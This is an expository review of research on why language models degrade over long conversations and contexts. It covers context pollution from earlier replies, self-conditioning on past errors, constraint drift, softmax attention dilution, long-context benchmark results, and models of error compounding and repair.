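Whether a model needs its old replies depends on what the user asks next. In these conversations, 36.4% of later user messages were new requests that made sense alone, and removing the replies made little difference there. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback, such as "Use Python instead of Java for the code example", and 33.1% referred back without saying what to change, such as "Reflect on your response". On both kinds of follow-up, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 did worse without their old replies, winning only about 40% and 30% of the comparisons. For example,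 if a user complains that the second reference in a list doesn't work, the model needs the list to know which reference the user means.

A model can also rely too heavily on its past replies, so that errors, invented details and quirks of style spread from one turn to the next. Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. In one conversation, the user asked for code that uses UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming another such method. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. When it couldn't see its earlier reply, it wrote the new code correctly. A model acting as judge found pollution in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies and in 39.3% of the conversations. Most often, the model stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply although the user had asked for something else.

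Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies in the three most common kinds of polluted case with unrelated text of the same length, and the judge no longer found pollution in any of them. This suggests that length alone doesn't cause the pollution, but the result is unsurprising, since a model can hardly carry over a bug from a reply that has been removed. In one of these tests, GPT-5.2 apologised for the text the researchers had inserted, saying that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

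The same study links pollution to the loss in sharded conversations. On 103 of the arithmetic problems, removing the model's replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the recovered cases, a detail the model had made up early had remained in the final answer. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) attributes 70% to 90% of errors in multi-turn conversations to mistakes carried over from earlier replies, and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn.

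These findings don't apply to every conversation. In Munnangi and Savage's medical test, the models' earlier mistakes weren't the main problem.

### Mistakes outside the transcript

Removing a mistake from the transcript is also not enough if an agent has already acted on it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied 319 cases in which an agent filling in a plan had saved a wrong entry, such as the wrong venue. They froze each case, edited the agent's history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They then measured the share of the next two or three unfinished entries that the new model got right. The wrong entry counted if it was among them.

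A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value in the first place lowered the score from 50% to 44%, even though the correct value was now visible. One possible reason is that the model treated the task as already done. The note was also a user message, while the false entry appeared as the agent's own action, so the difference in honesty between the two edits may not explain the whole gap.

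A second experiment, with everyday apps, supports the same conclusion. When a change to the data failed, agents completed 45% of tasks if the log showed the failure and 28% if it showed a success. An agent needs an accurate record of its mistakes to repair them. The helpful note also contained the right value, which the researchers knew but the agent would have had to look up.

### Errors that lead to more errors

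A model can carry a wrong assumption or a wrong entry into later replies. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that past errors can also make a model more likely to make new ones, an effect they call self-conditioning.

The model is given all the information it needs for the task, in a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives a word, looks up the number, and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

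To find out why, the researchers wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each step separately, so that a model got credit for correctly adding the new number to a wrong total, and an old error couldn't lower the score just by carrying over into the sum.

With an error-free history, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length itself reduces accuracy. The largest models tested, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. But all these models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Greater size did not reduce this effect, called self-conditioning, although it largely solved the problem of length.

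Sinha and colleagues suggest that early mistakes persist because models learn to predict the likeliest continuation, and the likeliest continuation of a transcript full of errors is another error. The same ability to continue a pattern lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Larger models are better at picking up patterns, which would explain why size doesn't help.

The effect may matter outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that some resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating earlier mistakes until they failed. These made up about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks described in text. The researchers concede that such judgements are subjective.

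A later experiment shows that an error can also persist without causing others. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, number a long series of records. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in the model's history so that it was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one correctly, but from the wrong number, and was still ten ahead 20 steps later. When software put the correct count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. Serval didn't establish whether a single reminder would have been enough.

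### Does it help to reason first?

Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. They suggest that training that rewards correct final answers may weaken the models' tendency to continue a pattern. They also suggest that the models work through each turn more independently because the software removes old reasoning from the transcript. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

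Weaker versions of the same idea worked less well. When models reasoned step by step only because the prompt told them to, they still got worse as the errors in their history increased. An instruction to recheck the total at every turn helped Google's Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely benefited, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Showing the model only the latest turns did help, but this task suits that approach because the latest total contains everything the model needs.

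The result seems to conflict with the sharded test, where the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost as much performance as the others, but the tasks differ. In the running-sum task, the model has all the information it needs for each step, so it can work without relying on its past answers. In a sharded conversation, it has to fill in missing information early on and later detect that it did so. Laban and colleagues also found that the two reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average, which left more room for assumptions.

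Later studies disagree about how well reasoning models catch their own errors, though they mostly use single problems. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step work, but less often on a logic test that depends more on recognising patterns. *FoE* (2026) found that reflection removed very few of the errors in models' reasoning. The models often reworded a passage and then continued with the same faulty logic. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra text in the context makes models reason for less time and check themselves less. Inserting a prompt to check everything again improved their answers, but less so when the context was long.

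### Breaking a rule without contradicting it

A mistake is easier to correct if something signals it. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) examines how often such a signal appears. The study used 816 puzzles about schedules, seating plans and logic grids, in which the user adds one to three constraints per turn over four to ten turns. Four open-weight models had to give a complete solution after every turn.

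In one seating puzzle, the user says in the first turn that Karen sits in position 3. By the fourth turn, Qwen3-8B has moved her to position 4. This breaks the user's rule, even though nobody has withdrawn it and all the rules can still be satisfied together.

Kawada distinguishes this from contradiction. After each turn, software extracts the new constraints and adds them to a list. A program called a solver then tests whether all the constraints on the list can be true together. If they can't, the model's record of the conversation contradicts itself. If they can, but the latest answer violates any of them, Kawada calls the failure satisfiable drift.

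Satisfiable drift is harder to catch because testing the list alone reveals no error. A user who asks the model to repeat the rules may get a correct summary next to a seating plan that breaks one of them. This fits Zhu and Yuan's finding that models can usually state the rule they have just broken. Catching the failure requires comparing every answer with every rule, which the study's software can do because the rules are formal.

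Catching the failure didn't guarantee a fix either. In the strongest method tested, the software told the model that its answer conflicted with the list and let it try again, up to twice. Retries fixed 4.0% of these conflicts for Qwen3-8B, 33.3% for gpt-oss-20b and 21.2% for gpt-oss-120b. After the retries, 98% to 100% of the remaining errors were satisfiable drift. The feedback didn't name the rule that an answer had broken, though it did name the clashing rules when the list contradicted itself. More specific feedback might have fixed more conflicts.

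Kawada concludes that models "rarely contradict themselves" after repair but forget what they have agreed to. The study's design makes the percentages weaker evidence for this than they appear. Every puzzle has a solution at every turn, so the list can contradict itself only if the software misreads a constraint. The drift category also includes answers that break a rule the user has only just given, which isn't forgetting. Qwen3-8B got 28% of answers wrong in the first turn, when there were no earlier rules to forget.

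With retries, gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% correct in the first turn to 40% in the tenth, and Qwen3-8B fell from 72% to 6%. Kawada calls this decline structural because the more capable models also showed it. But some of the decline would probably have occurred without a conversation, because later turns have more constraints and are harder puzzles. The study didn't give the models all the constraints in one message for comparison.

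### Which causes can training remove?

Early answers and long replies look most like training habits among the four causes Laban and colleagues identify. A model can instead ask a question or write less, and developers decide which replies to reward. Neglect of the middle turns may have more to do with how models handle long texts. Reliance on earlier attempts is the hardest to classify, because a model has to use the transcript, which contains its mistakes.

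A model's earlier output can strongly influence what it writes next. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small coding models often wrote nearly the same program again after seeing their failed attempt. Starting over without seeing it worked at least as well. Asking the models to explain first what had gone wrong reduced the copying, but even the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, only matched a fresh start and wrote 2.5 times as much text.

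Training can reduce the influence of an early mistake. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes training a model on the beginnings of failed solutions so that it learns to recover from a bad start. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* proposes rewarding a model for answering in a conversation as it would if it had received everything in one message. In *Found in Conversation*, training recovered most of the loss on sharded tasks, which also suggests that models can learn to drop an early guess. Sinha and colleagues limit their findings to current models and say these findings are "not inherent properties of transformers".

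However well a model is trained, it needs some reason to doubt its guess. According to research reviewed in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), models have difficulty correcting themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once they know where it is. In the snowball problem, the user unintentionally provides this feedback by giving the real numbers in later messages. A better-trained model could use those numbers to reject its first answer. Without them, nothing in the transcript would conflict with the assumed 100.

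## Does a longer context by itself make a model worse?

A longer context by itself usually makes a model worse, though for the best models the loss now appears only at much greater lengths. In 2025, researchers lengthened models' inputs without changing the questions, and nearly every model did worse. By September 2026, one model could find the right item in up to a million tokens with almost no errors. Scores still fall with length when a model has to work through a long text in several steps, partly because the task itself gets bigger.

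Context length is different from the number of turns. A conversation can fill a context window in two turns if the user pastes in many long contracts, and forty short turns may come to only a few thousand tokens. The performance loss on sharded tasks appears even in short conversations, so length can't be its main cause. To measure the effect of length separately, researchers usually put the whole task in a single message and pad it with irrelevant text.

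### The dilution argument

The theoretical case against long contexts starts from attention. A Transformer contains many small attention calculations, called heads, arranged in layers. When the model produces a token, each head compares the current position with the earlier tokens and gives each of them a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ into weights:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)]

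The weights add up to one, and the head's output is the weighted average of the information stored at each token. A head that has to pick out the word "nuts" from the first message of a dinner conversation works best when that word gets most of the weight.

Suppose the score of the relevant token exceeds every other score by at most *d*. Its weight is greatest when all the other tokens are exactly *d* below it, so among *n* tokens

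*w* ≤ *e*ᵈ / (*e*ᵈ + *n* − 1)

For *d* = 10, *e*ᵈ is about 22,000, which gives these limits:

| Tokens in the context | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 |

The relevant token's score is the same in all three rows, but its weight shrinks because every additional token, even an irrelevant one, receives a small share of the total.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a general version of this. If the scores stay within fixed limits, every token's weight must shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. They also proved that the scores do stay within such limits in a Transformer with a finite vocabulary, continuous layers and softmax attention over the whole text, so every head's attention must eventually spread out, regardless of training.

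They illustrated this with a small model trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. The last three sizes were far larger than any in its training, so the decline also reflects unfamiliar input.

### How far the argument reaches

The theorem guarantees dilution at some length, but that length depends on how large *d* can be and may be far beyond any real context window. The lead a token needs to keep half the weight grows only with the logarithm of *n*, from about 6.9 among 1,000 tokens to 13.8 among a million.

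Veličković and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in two of Google's Gemma models as they read about 4,000 tokens of code. No token's lead can exceed this gap. It averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion one, well below the 10 in the example, but it reached 14.8 and 32.7 respectively. With a lead of 14.8, a token could hold about 72% of the weight among a million tokens, and with 32.7 it could hold practically all of it. Attention in an average head would therefore dilute quickly, but in the sharpest heads it might not dilute noticeably at any context length in use today.

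Developers can also change the assumptions:

- **Scaling with length.** Veličković and colleagues mention earlier proposals to multiply the scores by log *n*. The lead then grows as fast as it needs to, and for any original lead above 1 the limit on the weight approaches one as the text gets longer. Their own method adjusts the sharpness of the softmax according to how spread out the weights already are. It helped only a little on the toy task, raising accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items, and they stress that it doesn't escape the theorem.
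- **Sparse or local attention.** If a head considers only the 2,000 best-scoring tokens out of a million, *n* is 2,000, and a lead of 10 allows a weight of 0.92. The relevant token has to be among those 2,000, of course.
- **Retrieval.** Software, or the model itself, can pick out the relevant passages first, so that the model answers from a short text.

The theorem also covers stacks of layers, so adding layers doesn't remove the limit. But the limit applies to one token in one head. Several heads can pick up the same fact, the fact may occupy several tokens, and later layers can amplify a weak signal if the irrelevant contributions roughly cancel out. A weight of 0.02 therefore doesn't mean the model has lost the information.

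Dilution is thus a structural limit on Transformers that use ordinary softmax attention over their whole context, not on language models in general. The theorem doesn't establish that dilution causes the errors people see in practice.

### Lengthening the input without changing the question

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that, in tests of 18 models, performance fell as the input grew, even when the context window wasn't full. Chroma benefits from this finding because it sells retrieval software, which customers use to keep contexts short, but it did publish its code.

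In the main test, the researchers hid a sentence in a long collection of essays or papers and asked about it. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the hidden answer was to write every week. Performance fell as the surrounding text grew, even though the question and answer stayed the same, so a harder question can't explain the decline. It fell faster when the hidden sentence was less similar to the question. Similar sentences that didn't answer the question, such as one giving advice from a college professor, also lowered performance more in longer texts.

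The position of the sentence made no notable difference. Position had been the best-known explanation since the paper *Lost in the Middle* found that models had most trouble with information in the middle of a long input.

Another of Chroma's tests is closer to a conversation. Models answered 306 questions about a user's past chats, using either the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did clearly better with the short version. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the history didn't give the dates, although it did. Letting models reason first improved scores on both versions, but they still did better with the short one. However, the full history also requires the model to find the right passages, so this test doesn't measure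 the effect of length alone.

In Chroma's simplest test, models copied a long string of identical words with one odd word among them, such as "apples" in a row of "apple". All the models got worse as the string grew from 25 words to 10,000. At around 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B began to write instead that it needed to "get some fresh air". But a longer string also requires a longer answer, with more chances to go wrong, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of context length. Chroma does not explain the mechanism behind any of these results.

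### When the model can find everything it needs

A model might do worse on a long text only because it fails to find the relevant part. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out this explanation in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and coding, put the facts at the beginning and the question at the end, and inserted filler between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word.

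A longer context can make a model worse at using information while barely affecting its ability to find it. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. This resembles the conversations in which a model breaks a rule that it can still state.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space, which should distract the model less. Llama and the other small open model, Mistral 7B, still lost at least 7% on every task with 30,000 blanks. Finally, they masked the filler so the model could not attend to it. Under the dilution argument, accuracy should not fall here, because the attention weights are divided among the same tokens as in the short problem. But with 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list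 fell from 97% to 47%, and Mistral's from 66% to 32%.

So dilution can't be the whole explanation. Masking still leaves the facts far from the question, and Du and colleagues connect the loss in performance to earlier findings that training biases models towards certain positions. If that is right, different training could reduce the loss.

They also tested distance by putting the blanks first and the facts right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. In that version, though, the blanks again compete for attention, whereas masking them removes the competition but keeps the distance. Neither experiment removes both, so the paper's title, which attributes the drop to "context length alone", claims slightly more than either experiment shows.

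Larger commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 blanks between the facts and the question, GPT-4o's score did not drop on addition and fell 7 points on school mathematics, where Gemini 2.0's score rose 6.2 points. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on general knowledge, but its results are hard to trust because the table lists identical figures for it on two unrelated tasks.

Du and colleagues propose a remedy that is easy to automate. The model first recites the relevant facts, and the software then gives it a new, short prompt containing only those facts and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this method raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to its 70.6% without filler. GPT-4o gained up to about 4 points on a standard long-document test. The method works only if the model can tell which facts matter. In a long conversation, those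 facts may include an allergy mentioned forty turns earlier.

### Small errors that add up

A context can grow because it contains irrelevant filler or because the task itself is longer, as when a model adds two 100-digit numbers instead of two 10-digit numbers. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) derived a formula for how accuracy falls as such tasks get longer.

They start by imagining a model that does the task perfectly. The real model differs from it slightly, and gives some weight to tokens it should ignore. These small errors push its output away from the correct one in *q* independent directions, which correspond roughly to the plausible wrong answers at each step. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the push in each direction follows a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the length of the task, *c*. The model makes a mistake once the total push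 crosses a threshold. The probability *a* that the whole answer is right is then

*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here *r* is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. Γ is the gamma function, which is defined by an integral, and γ is the same integral cut off at the second number in the brackets.

With *q* = 2 the formula reduces to *a* = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)). If *r* is 0.0001, the model is right 98% of the time at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, accuracy would fall much more slowly, from 98% at length 50 to about 93% at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli found that this simpler rule didn't fit their data well. They suggest that errors are correlated because a wrongly processed token early in the context affects every later step.

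Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with 200,000 prompts and eight tasks, including reversing lists, multiplying numbers and listing the moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It fitted well in almost every case. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. They suspected that the model was switching between methods, and when they told it which method to use, the formula fitted the results.

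The experiments measured only final answers, so a good fit doesn't prove that attention is the source of the errors. A version in which the errors are uncorrelated, so that their variance grows in proportion to *c* rather than *c*², fitted equally well on average. The tasks are also very different from ordinary conversation, because they are repetitive, have one right answer and use only a few kinds of token.

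The formula suggests why a model can seem reliable and then fail abruptly as a task grows. Accuracy depends on *r* and *c* only through *rc*², so a model needs a quarter of the noise to handle twice the length equally well. As long as *r* is above zero, accuracy must eventually collapse, but engineers can make the collapse happen at a greater length by reducing *r*.

Developers can sometimes reduce these errors without a new model. Raju and Netrapalli prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying, so that every digit was labeled with its place. With this prompt, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one. For these tasks, a model can also avoid the problem altogether by writing a short program.

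### Scores at up to a million tokens

The experiments above mostly used models from 2024 and 2025. To see whether the decline persists, one can compare successive models on the same test at the same length. The most useful test for this is MRCR v2, which OpenAI publishes. It hides several nearly identical requests and their replies in a long text and asks the model to reproduce a particular one, say the reply to the fifth request. The version with eight requests gives these scores, in per cent, with K standing for thousands of tokens:

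| Model | 128K–256K | 256K–512K | 512K–1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0 | 96.3 |

*Introducing GPT-5.5* (OpenAI, April 2026) reports the figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports the others. In the longest range, the score rose from 36.6% to 96.3% within a few model releases, although GPT-5.6 Sol did no better there than GPT-5.5. Below 128K tokens, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored within three points of each other, so nearly all of GPT-5.5's advantage came at greater lengths. GPT-5.5 scored higher at 128K–256K than at 64K–128K, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

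On the day of the release, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long contexts. He was going by the published scores and hadn't yet tried the model.

Other companies' models were much weaker on this test in the spring. In OpenAI's April table, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 59.2% at 128K–256K tokens and 32.2% at 512K–1M. The coding-tool vendor CodingFleet lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 84.9% and 26.3% in the same two ranges. According to the news site Aigazine, however, the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached 78.3% at a million tokens. If both Claude figures are right, either the test conditions differed or the newer model was much worse at this task.

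Scores also can't show a decline beyond the longest input tested. GPT-5.2 seemed to hold up well partly because its context window ended at 256,000 tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the decline beyond that point became visible only when GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million tokens. Astra's nearly flat curve could also drop past a million.

MRCR mainly tests whether a model can find the right passage, but Du and colleagues showed that a model can find everything it needs and still get the answer wrong. GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, is harder. The model reads a long list of connections between nodes with meaningless names. In the "parents" version, it has to name every node that points to a given one. In the breadth-first search (BFS) version, it starts from one node and follows the connections outward, step by step. The F1 score penalises both missing and wrong nodes.

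| Model | BFS, 256K | BFS, 1M | Parents, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 9.4 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 41.2 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 83.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 97.5 |

The first three rows are from OpenAI's April announcement. The other two are from the website Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which appeared in June.

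Newer models do better at both 256,000 and a million tokens, and the drop between the two lengths has shrunk. On BFS, GPT-5.4 lost 53 points, GPT-5.5 lost 28, Opus 4.8 lost 18 and Mythos 5 lost 12. But as Chroma points out, a longer GraphWalks input contains a larger graph, so the search becomes harder. Mythos 5 would probably lose some of those 12 points even if length had no effect of its own.

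Mythos 5's scores at a million tokens support this. It scored 97.5 when it had to find direct connections and 79.4 when it had to follow them step by step. The inputs were the same length, so the gap must come from what the model had to do with the text.

On these tests, the decline has started at longer inputs with roughly each new generation of models. The best scores for finding a passage now barely drop up to a million tokens. The best scores for following connections still fall as inputs get longer, though far less than they did in the spring. OpenAI's announcement of Astra reports no GraphWalks score, so it doesn't show whether the model is equally good at using what it finds.

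A million tokens is also much more than most conversations need. If a leading model forgets a nut allergy a few thousand tokens into planning a dinner, context length is unlikely to be the reason. Length matters more for small models, some of which lost accuracy within 7,000 tokens in Du and colleagues' tests, and for agents with logs of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

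## Does drift keep growing, or does it level off?

Drift levels off if something brings the conversation back on course, though it may settle at a level that makes the model useless. Otherwise drift keeps growing, and every long enough conversation goes wrong. Experiments have found both patterns.

### The compounding-error argument

The best-known case for endless growth comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made it. Each token a model writes has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones. If these errors are independent and nothing can undo them, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is

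*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.01, the chance that the answer is still correct is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. With *e* = 0.001, it falls to 50% after about 700 tokens, roughly a page of text.

In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" but still concluded that errors accumulate exponentially. He thought training could cover perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but not the long tail of unusual ones. He still held this view in September 2025, when he described the problem on a slide as "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He proposes a system that plans its whole answer in an abstract form before putting it into words.

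LeCun's formula covers a single answer, and he was not arguing that people must supervise models. One can apply the formula to a conversation by letting *n* count turns. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions the formula needs in both cases: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether real systems fit these assumptions.

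### Are errors independent and equally important?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the first two assumptions. Most tokens merely complete a phrase or follow from grammar, they argue, and a model rarely gets these wrong. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context. If *k* of the *n* tokens are key tokens of this sort, the probability becomes

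*P* ≈ (1 − *e*ₖₑᵧ)ᵏ × (1 − *e*ₙₒₙ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where *e*ₖₑᵧ and *e*ₙₒₙ are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens in which 90 are key tokens with an error rate of 1% and the others are safe. It is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% under LeCun's formula.

But if key tokens always make up 9% of the text, the decay is still exponential, only slower. At 10,000 tokens the same answer would be correct about 0.01% of the time. The decay is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If that number stops growing, reliability stops falling. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and concede that nobody has measured *k* and both error rates on one benchmark. Elsewhere they describe the share of key tokens as "small and stable", which would make the decay exponential. Their best evidence for a limit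 on key tokens is a method that compresses a model's context by 99% with little loss of accuracy. However, that concerns how much a model needs to read, which may differ from how many decisions it has to get right.

A user can keep adding requirements during a conversation, which gives the model more to get right. Kawada suggests this as an explanation for the steep decline on puzzles that gain new rules at every turn. If a model follows each rule 98% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all of 5 rules 90% of the time but all of 20 rules only 67% of the time.

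Errors aren't independent either, but this doesn't always make long answers more reliable. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that after a wrong key token, the model continues in a way that fits the mistake, so errors cluster. This leaves more answers free of errors, but the ones that go wrong stay wrong for longer. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, give an example. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Yet when Llama 2-13B multiplied five-digit numbers, it gave the correct last digit an average probability of 0.13 if it had written the earlier digits itself, and 0.43 if the researchers had filled them in correctly. The researchers infer that the model can internally distinguish right from wrong digits in its context, and may keep making errors after the first. This resembles self-conditioning,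 and it would make long answers fail faster than the simple formula predicts.

### What a repair rate changes

The third assumption, that no error is recoverable, matters most for conversations. Miranda proposes replacing it with a model that has two states, on course and off course, and some probability of getting back on course.

Suppose a conversation goes off course with probability *p* = 0.05 per turn, and something repairs it with probability *r* = 0.20 per turn. In the long run, the share of time it spends off course is

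*p* / (*p* + *r*) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%

Without repair, a conversation eventually goes off course permanently. The table gives the probability that a conversation that starts on course will be off course after a given number of turns.

| Turns | No repair | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 22% | 15% |
| 10 | 40% | 38% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 59% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 80% | 20% |
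| Long run | 100% | 83% | 20% |

Drift levels off whenever the repair rate *r* is above zero, but with *r* = 0.01 it levels off at 83%, which is hardly better than not levelling off. Telling that case from one with no repair would also take far more than ten turns.

LeCun's formula still correctly gives the probability that a conversation has never gone off course. After 50 turns, this is 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%, whatever the repair rate. This probability matters when a single lapse does lasting damage, such as an agent deleting the wrong file. It matters less when planning a nut-free dinner, because a lapse does no harm if it is corrected before the menu is final.

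The dispute is then about how large the repair rate is and where the repair comes from. The model might detect its own mistake, a program might reject a faulty reply, or the user might complain. If nearly all the repair comes from the user, a conversation that looks stable will drift once the user stops paying attention. Miranda's post proposes comparing models working alone with models whose steps go through a strict checker, such as the proof-checking program Lean, so that they can back up and try again, but it reports no results.

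### Measuring drift against GPT-4.1

Dongre and colleagues tested the belief that drift grows without limit and concluded that it settles at an equilibrium. They measured drift as the KL divergence from GPT-4.1.

To see how this measure behaves, suppose the next word can only be "lemon" or "almond". The tested model gives each 50%, and the reference gives lemon 90% and almond 10%. The divergence is

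0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

If the reference assigned "almond" a probability of only 0.1%, the divergence would be 2.76. The divergence rises sharply when the tested model often writes words to which the reference assigns almost no probability.

Dongre and colleagues describe how the divergence *D* changes from one turn to the next as

*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

Here *g* is the systematic change, which depends on the current divergence, *η* is random noise of at most *ε*, and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. The equilibrium *D*\* is the level at which the expected change is zero. Drift levels off if *g* lowers the divergence when it is above *D*\* and raises it when it is below. This restoring force plays the same role as the repair rate in the two-state example.

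They looked for this pattern in two settings. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B rewrote a passage over eight turns. The models had to use exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words, while later messages asked for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In some runs, a reminder of the original rules appeared at turns 3 and 6. One published example uses a limit of 130 words and a reminder at turn 4. In that example, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 170 words, then 160, then 125 after the reminder.

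The second setting was τ-bench, which simulates conversations between a customer and a service agent in retail or at an airline. The tested models played the customer, so drift here means that the customer loses sight of what they wanted, such as exchanging a keyboard. Reminders of the customer's goal came at turns 4 and 7. OpenAI's o1 rated how well each message fitted the goal and the customer's profile, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are averages over all turns:

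| Model | Divergence | With reminders | Rating | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Without reminders, the divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band and did not climb. Reminders lowered it by 6% to 12% and raised the ratings by 16% to 27%. Even with reminders, the ratings stayed well below 4, so these customers never stuck to their goals very well.

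Dongre and colleagues estimated the equilibrium by plotting each change in divergence against the level before it and fitting a straight line with intercept *a* and slope *b*. The equilibrium is the point where the line crosses zero, *D*\* = −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. They describe a consistent downward shift with reminders, but their estimate for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

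### Is there a restoring force?

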